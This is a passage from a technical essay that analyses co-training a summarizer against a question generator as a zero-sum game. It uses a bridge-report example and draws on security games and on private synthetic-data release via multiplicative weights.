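Every summary holds two facts, so these probabilities add up to 2. If the summarizer ever keeps only the three most important facts, then

$$3-v\left(\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=2,\qquad v=\tfrac{8}{7}$$

The name and the date are worth less than 8/7, so leaving them out is consistent with the formula.

Keeping fact i reduces the summarizer's average loss by g_i w_i, where g_i is the probability that the generator asks about that fact. At equilibrium, this reduction must be the same for all three facts, because otherwise the summarizer would change its mixture. The generator's probabilities g_i are therefore proportional to 1/w_i.

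| Fact | Importance | Summary keeps it | Generator asks about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry warning | 8 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Crack | 4 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Repair deadline | 2 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Inspector's name | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection date | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To get these probabilities, the summarizer writes about the warning and the crack 4/7 of the time, the warning and the deadline 2/7 of the time, and the crack and the deadline 1/7 of the time.

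Like the Chooser, the generator asks most often about the least valuable of the three facts. It would gain 8 by catching a missing lorry warning, but the warning is missing only one time in seven. A developer who judged each fact's importance by how often the generator asks about it would therefore rank the three in reverse order.

The same calculation appears in research on security games, in which a defender can guard only some of the targets an attacker might choose. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) analyses games in which the payoffs for separate targets add up. In these games, only the probability of guarding each target matters, and those probabilities can always be produced by some random choice among actual assignments of guards.

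A cutoff formula in *GUARD* (2025), a paper on test cases for game-solving algorithms, shows how far down the list protection reaches. With facts in order of importance and room for R of them, it is the largest l for which

$$\sum_{s=1}^{l}\frac{w_s-w_l}{w_s}<R$$

Each term is the probability with which the summary must keep a more important fact s so that asking about s is no more rewarding than asking about fact l. If the terms sum to less than the budget, the summary has some room left for fact l. With a budget of 2, the repair deadline gets some space because its sum is 1.25, while the name gets none because its sum is 2.125.

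When the summary has room for three facts, the name and the date both pass the test. The equilibrium summary would then include each of them 30% of the time, the deadline 65% of the time, and the warning 91% of the time. Readers would score 0.78 on average, compared with 0.875 if the summary always kept the top three facts. Some of the extra space goes to trivial facts because the generator would otherwise ask about them.

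The number of questions matters less. The equilibrium doesn't change if a quiz contains several independent questions. If a quiz has two questions that must be about different facts, the generator always asks about the deadline, and the summary keeps the warning, the crack and the deadline with probabilities 7/8, 3/4 and 3/8.

In real documents, the value of preserving one fact can depend on which others are preserved, since a question may need two facts, or one fact may help the examinee guess another. Clanin and Bhattacharya note that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general when payoffs are not additive, so no known method is efficient for every large case. The zero-sum analysis in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (2020) also assumes that both players know each target's value. In a summary quiz, someone would first have to supply the importance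 weights.

### What the generator knows before it asks

A generator might learn the summarizer's habits without seeing the summary it is about to test. Security planners worry about attackers in this position. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes systems that choose patrols at random for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals. The designers assume that an attacker has watched long enough to learn the probabilities but doesn't know today's patrol.

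In a finite zero-sum game, this knowledge doesn't help the attacker, because the defender's best mixture already limits the attacker's average gain, whatever the response. Even if the generator knew that the summary would omit the warning one time in seven, the crack two times in seven and the deadline four times in seven, it would gain only 8/7 on average.

Reading the actual summary does help. The generator can then ask about the most important missing fact every time. If the summary keeps the warning and the crack, the generator gains 2. If the warning is there without the crack, it gains 4, and if the warning is missing, it gains 8. Randomizing can't help the summarizer any more, because the average of several losses is never below the smallest of them. The mixture that was best against the other generator would now lose

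$$\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot 2+\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 4+\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot 8=\tfrac{24}{7}\approx 3.43$$

The best summary always keeps the warning and the crack, as it did under minimax coverage with importance weights.

However, it could be hard to find through training. Six of the ten possible pairs lack the warning, and all six lose 8, so a summary with the crack and the deadline does no better than one with the inspector's name and the date. The summarizer would have to include the warning by chance before the reward favored keeping the crack.

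With equal weights, a generator that reads the summary would win every time unless all five facts fit in the summary, so the reward would carry no signal. If the generator couldn't see the summary, equal weights would lead the summarizer to keep each fact with probability 2/5.

### Whose priorities the equilibrium protects

Readers ask about each fact in proportion to its importance, so their average scores show how well each outcome serves them.

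| Generator | Facts in the summary | Readers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary, gains importance | Warning and crack | 0.75 |
| Can't see the summary, gains importance | Mixture of three pairs | 0.66 |
| Can't see the summary, gains 1 for any missing fact | Each fact 2/5 of the time | 0.40 |
| Unchanging, prefers names and dates | Name and date | 0.125 |

Co-training is a large improvement over the unchanging generator in every row. But the mixture serves readers less well than always keeping the top two facts, and one summary in seven leaves out the warning. The summarizer still uses the mixture because a predictable choice would do worse in the game. If every summary kept the warning and the crack, the generator would always ask about the deadline and gain 2 instead of 8/7.

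Unlike the generator, a lorry driver doesn't study past summaries to find out what they tend to omit. If readers keep asking at their usual rates, and the loss from each unanswered question equals the importance of the missing fact, the average loss is 0.375 with the top two facts and 1.125 with the mixture. Randomizing protects the summarizer against a generator that adapts to its omissions, which readers don't do. The equilibrium depends on how the payoff is defined, so it may not give readers the best summary on average.

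For the summary to favor important facts, the weights also have to be in the generator's reward. Suppose the summarizer's penalty for failing a question equals the importance of the fact asked about, but the generator gains 1 for asking about any missing fact. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and at equilibrium the summary keeps all five facts equally often, even though the summarizer's reward is weighted. About 70% of the questions concern the name or the date.

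This happens because the generator would stop asking about any fact that the summary kept more often than the others, and the summarizer would then have no reason to keep it. Similarly, in Clanin and Bhattacharya's equilibrium conditions, when both players randomize, the attacker's payoffs determine how often the defender guards each target, and the defender's payoffs determine how often the attacker strikes it. A developer who wants to protect the lorry warning must therefore make the generator's reward reflect its importance, because changing only the summarizer's reward would change the questions but not what the summary keeps.

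Another option is to limit how far the generator's questions can depart from readers'. Suppose the generator gains 1 for any missing fact but can't ask about a fact more than 1.5 times as often as readers do. Then at most 37.5% of its questions can be about the deadline, the name and the date, and the rest must be about the warning and the crack. If it splits the remaining 62.5% equally between those two facts, each comes up more often than any other, and the summarizer's only best response is to keep both. At equilibrium, readers then get the summary they want. Setting such a limit requires at least a rough estimate of what readers ask, but not separate importance weights.

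### The query release game

In another setting, reaching equilibrium guarantees good answers to every question in a chosen class. In *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2018) consider an organization that wants to let analysts query confidential records without exposing the people in them. It can publish made-up records that give nearly the same answers to statistical questions as the real ones.

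Suppose the confidential database, D, describes thousands of bridges, one per record. A query q is a question about what share of the bridges have some property, such as a crack, and q(D) is the true share. For a single record x, q(x) is 1 if the bridge has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

A data player chooses a made-up record x, and a query player chooses a query q. The payoff is

$$A(x,q)=q(D)-q(x)$$

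The data player tries to make the payoff small, and the query player tries to make it large. A mixed strategy for the data player gives each possible record a probability, so it is a made-up database, written D̂. The query player looks for a query on which D̂ gives too low an answer. The class of queries also includes the opposite of each query, so the query player can catch answers that are too high as well. For example, the opposite of the share of bridges with a crack is the share without one.

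The value of this game is 0. The data player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by drawing records from the true database, because D̂ then gives the right answer to every query. The query player can guarantee 0 by asking a query and its opposite equally often, because their errors cancel.

Actual computation usually stops slightly short of an equilibrium. In Vietri, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *New Oracle-Efficient Algorithms for Private Synthetic Data Release*, a pair of mixed strategies, D̂ for the data player and Q̂ for the query player, is an α-approximate equilibrium if

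$$\max_q A(\hat D,q)-\alpha\;\le\;A(\hat D,\hat Q)\;\le\;\min_x A(x,\hat Q)+\alpha$$

The theorem is that if neither player can gain more than α by switching strategies, D̂ answers every query in the class with error at most 2α.

The proof is short. Against Q̂, records drawn from the true database have an average payoff of 0, so at least one record must have a payoff of 0 or less. The right-hand inequality therefore gives A(D̂, Q̂) ≤ α. Putting this into the left-hand inequality gives

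$$q(D)-q(\hat D)=A(\hat D,q)\le 2\alpha$$

for every query q. The same limit applies to the opposite query, for which the error has the opposite sign, so q(D̂) − q(D) is also at most 2α.

*How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (Neel, Roth and Wu, 2018) gives the error as α instead of 2α because it defines an approximate equilibrium differently. It compares each player's guarantee with the value of the game, which is a stricter requirement here.

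### Finding the equilibrium by repeated play

Hsu and colleagues find an approximate equilibrium with a rule called multiplicative weights. Each player starts by giving all its actions equal probability. After each round, it makes actions that would have done well more likely and the others less likely. If the query in round t was q_t, the data player changes the probability of each record x according to

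$$p_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,e^{-\eta\,(q_t(D)-q_t(x))}$$

where η sets the size of the step and the symbol ∝ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The query player uses the same rule with the opposite sign in the exponent, because it wants a large payoff.

Suppose 70% of the real bridges have cracks, but only half of the made-up ones do. A query about cracks multiplies the weight of each cracked made-up bridge by e^(0.3η) and that of each sound one by e^(−0.7η). With η = 0.1, the share of made-up bridges with cracks rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the query player always picks the query with the larger error, this share passes 70% after nine rounds. The query player then asks about sound bridges, which pushes the share back down.

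The analysis rests on regret, which is how much better a player could have done, on average per round, by using the best single action throughout. Multiplicative weights keeps regret small. Let Ā be the average payoff over all rounds, D̄ and Q̄ the players' average strategies, and R_data and R_query their regrets. By the definition of regret,

$$\max_q A(\bar D,q)=\bar A+R_{\text{query}},\qquad \min_x A(x,\bar Q)=\bar A-R_{\text{data}}$$

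The payoff A(D̄, Q̄) lies between the minimum and the maximum, which differ by R_data + R_query. The average strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium, with α equal to the sum of the regrets. The argument doesn't require the players' choices to converge, so it holds even if they cycle.

*Dual Query* (Gaboardi, Gallego Arias and colleagues, 2015) bounds the number of rounds needed to reach an approximate equilibrium. If one player uses multiplicative weights over n actions and the other always plays a nearly best response, 16 ln(n)/α² rounds are enough for an error of α. With a million queries as the actions and an error of 0.1, that is about 22,000 rounds, and halving the error takes four times as many.

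### What a length limit takes away

The guarantee for the query release game depends on the data player being able to represent the true database, which makes the game's value 0. A summarizer would have the same option only if it could copy the whole document.

With a budget, the value is a larger number v*, the smallest worst-case loss that any summary or mixture of summaries can achieve. The same proof shows that an α-approximate equilibrium has a worst-case loss of at most v* + 2α. The summarizer therefore does nearly as well as it can, but its loss may still be high. In the five-fact game with equal weights, v* is 3/5, so even at an exact equilibrium the examinee fails three questions in five.

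Statistical queries also suit compression much better than questions about a report. If privacy didn't matter, the organization could publish a random sample of the real records. By the bound used earlier for fixed question lists, with queries in place of summaries and records in place of questions, 875 records would answer a million queries to within 0.1, with 95% probability. Leaving one bridge out of the sample barely changes a share, but a driver who asks whether lorries may cross a particular bridge needs the one sentence that answers the question.

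DualQuery, an algorithm by Gaboardi and colleagues, directly links length to accuracy. It adds one record to its output in each round. Stopping after 100 rounds would shorten the output, but the error bound for a million queries would then be about 1.5. Since the answers lie between 0 and 1, that bound guarantees nothing, though the actual error could be much smaller.

Even a long output carries a guarantee only for the chosen class of queries. Gaboardi and colleagues warn that the synthetic data may differ from the real data in other respects. Choosing the reasonable questions raises the same problem, because an equilibrium guarantees nothing about questions the generator can't produce.

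Forcing the query player to vary its questions weakens the guarantee further. Hsu and colleagues cap each query's probability at 1/s to protect the analysts' privacy, so their result covers all but s queries. If more than s queries had large errors, the query player could expose them by spreading its probability evenly over them, but it can't concentrate on fewer than s. Hsu and colleagues find the badly answered queries and answer them separately. The repetition penalties used on co-trained generators could weaken a summary quiz in the same way.

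### From average play to the summary a reader gets

Multiplicative weights can't keep a weight for every possible summary, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^750 strings of 150 tokens. Gaboardi and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, since the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of attributes. They had the query player use multiplicative weights instead, and used an optimization program to find the data player's best record in each round. This let them answer millions of queries about a Netflix dataset with over 17,000 attributes.

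A developer could adapt this by keeping a weight for each kind of question, finding the best summary for the current weights, and raising the weights of the facts it leaves out. In the five-fact game, a missing fact's weight would grow by a factor of e^(ηw_i). Over many rounds, the weights of the warning, the crack and the deadline must grow at about the same average rate. Otherwise one fact would dominate the quiz and the summarizer would start keeping it. Exactly one of the three is missing in each round, so the warning must be missing in about 1/7 of rounds, the crack in 2/7 and the deadline in 4/7, which are the equilibrium frequencies.

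As in the two-topic game, each saved version always makes the same choice, which here means including the same pair of facts. Using one version from a random round for every report would carry about a one-in-seven chance of leaving the lorry warning out of all of them. Choosing a saved version at random for each report would instead leave the warning out of about one report in seven.

Either way, a driver reads one summary, so averaging over summaries improves only the summarizer's expected score. In the query release game, by contrast, each analyst receives the whole made-up database, so averaging over many records improves each analyst's answers. Giving every reader several different summaries would help, but it would use several times the budget.

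Training a language model is not guaranteed to reach even the average. The theorem requires small regret or nearly best responses, and a few GRPO updates may produce neither. The summarizer also has no incentive at equilibrium to keep its probabilities right, because each of the three pairs loses 8/7 against the generator's equilibrium questions. It would lose the same amount if it stopped choosing the warning and the crack four times as often as the crack and the deadline. Only the generator's reactions can correct a drift away from the right mixture, and they come after the drift has begun.

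A developer can test how close training is to equilibrium by freezing both models, then training a new generator against the frozen summarizer and a new summarizer against the frozen generator. At an exact equilibrium, neither new model can do better than the one it replaces. Failure to improve doesn't prove equilibrium, though, because the new models may be too weak to find an improvement that exists.

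The current score alone can be misleading. Suppose the frozen summarizer always keeps the warning and the crack, and the frozen generator asks its equilibrium questions. The summarizer's average loss is 8/7, the value of the game, but a new generator could raise it to 2 by asking only about the deadline. This summarizer therefore fails the test, although it gives readers 0.75, compared with 0.66 from one that passes.
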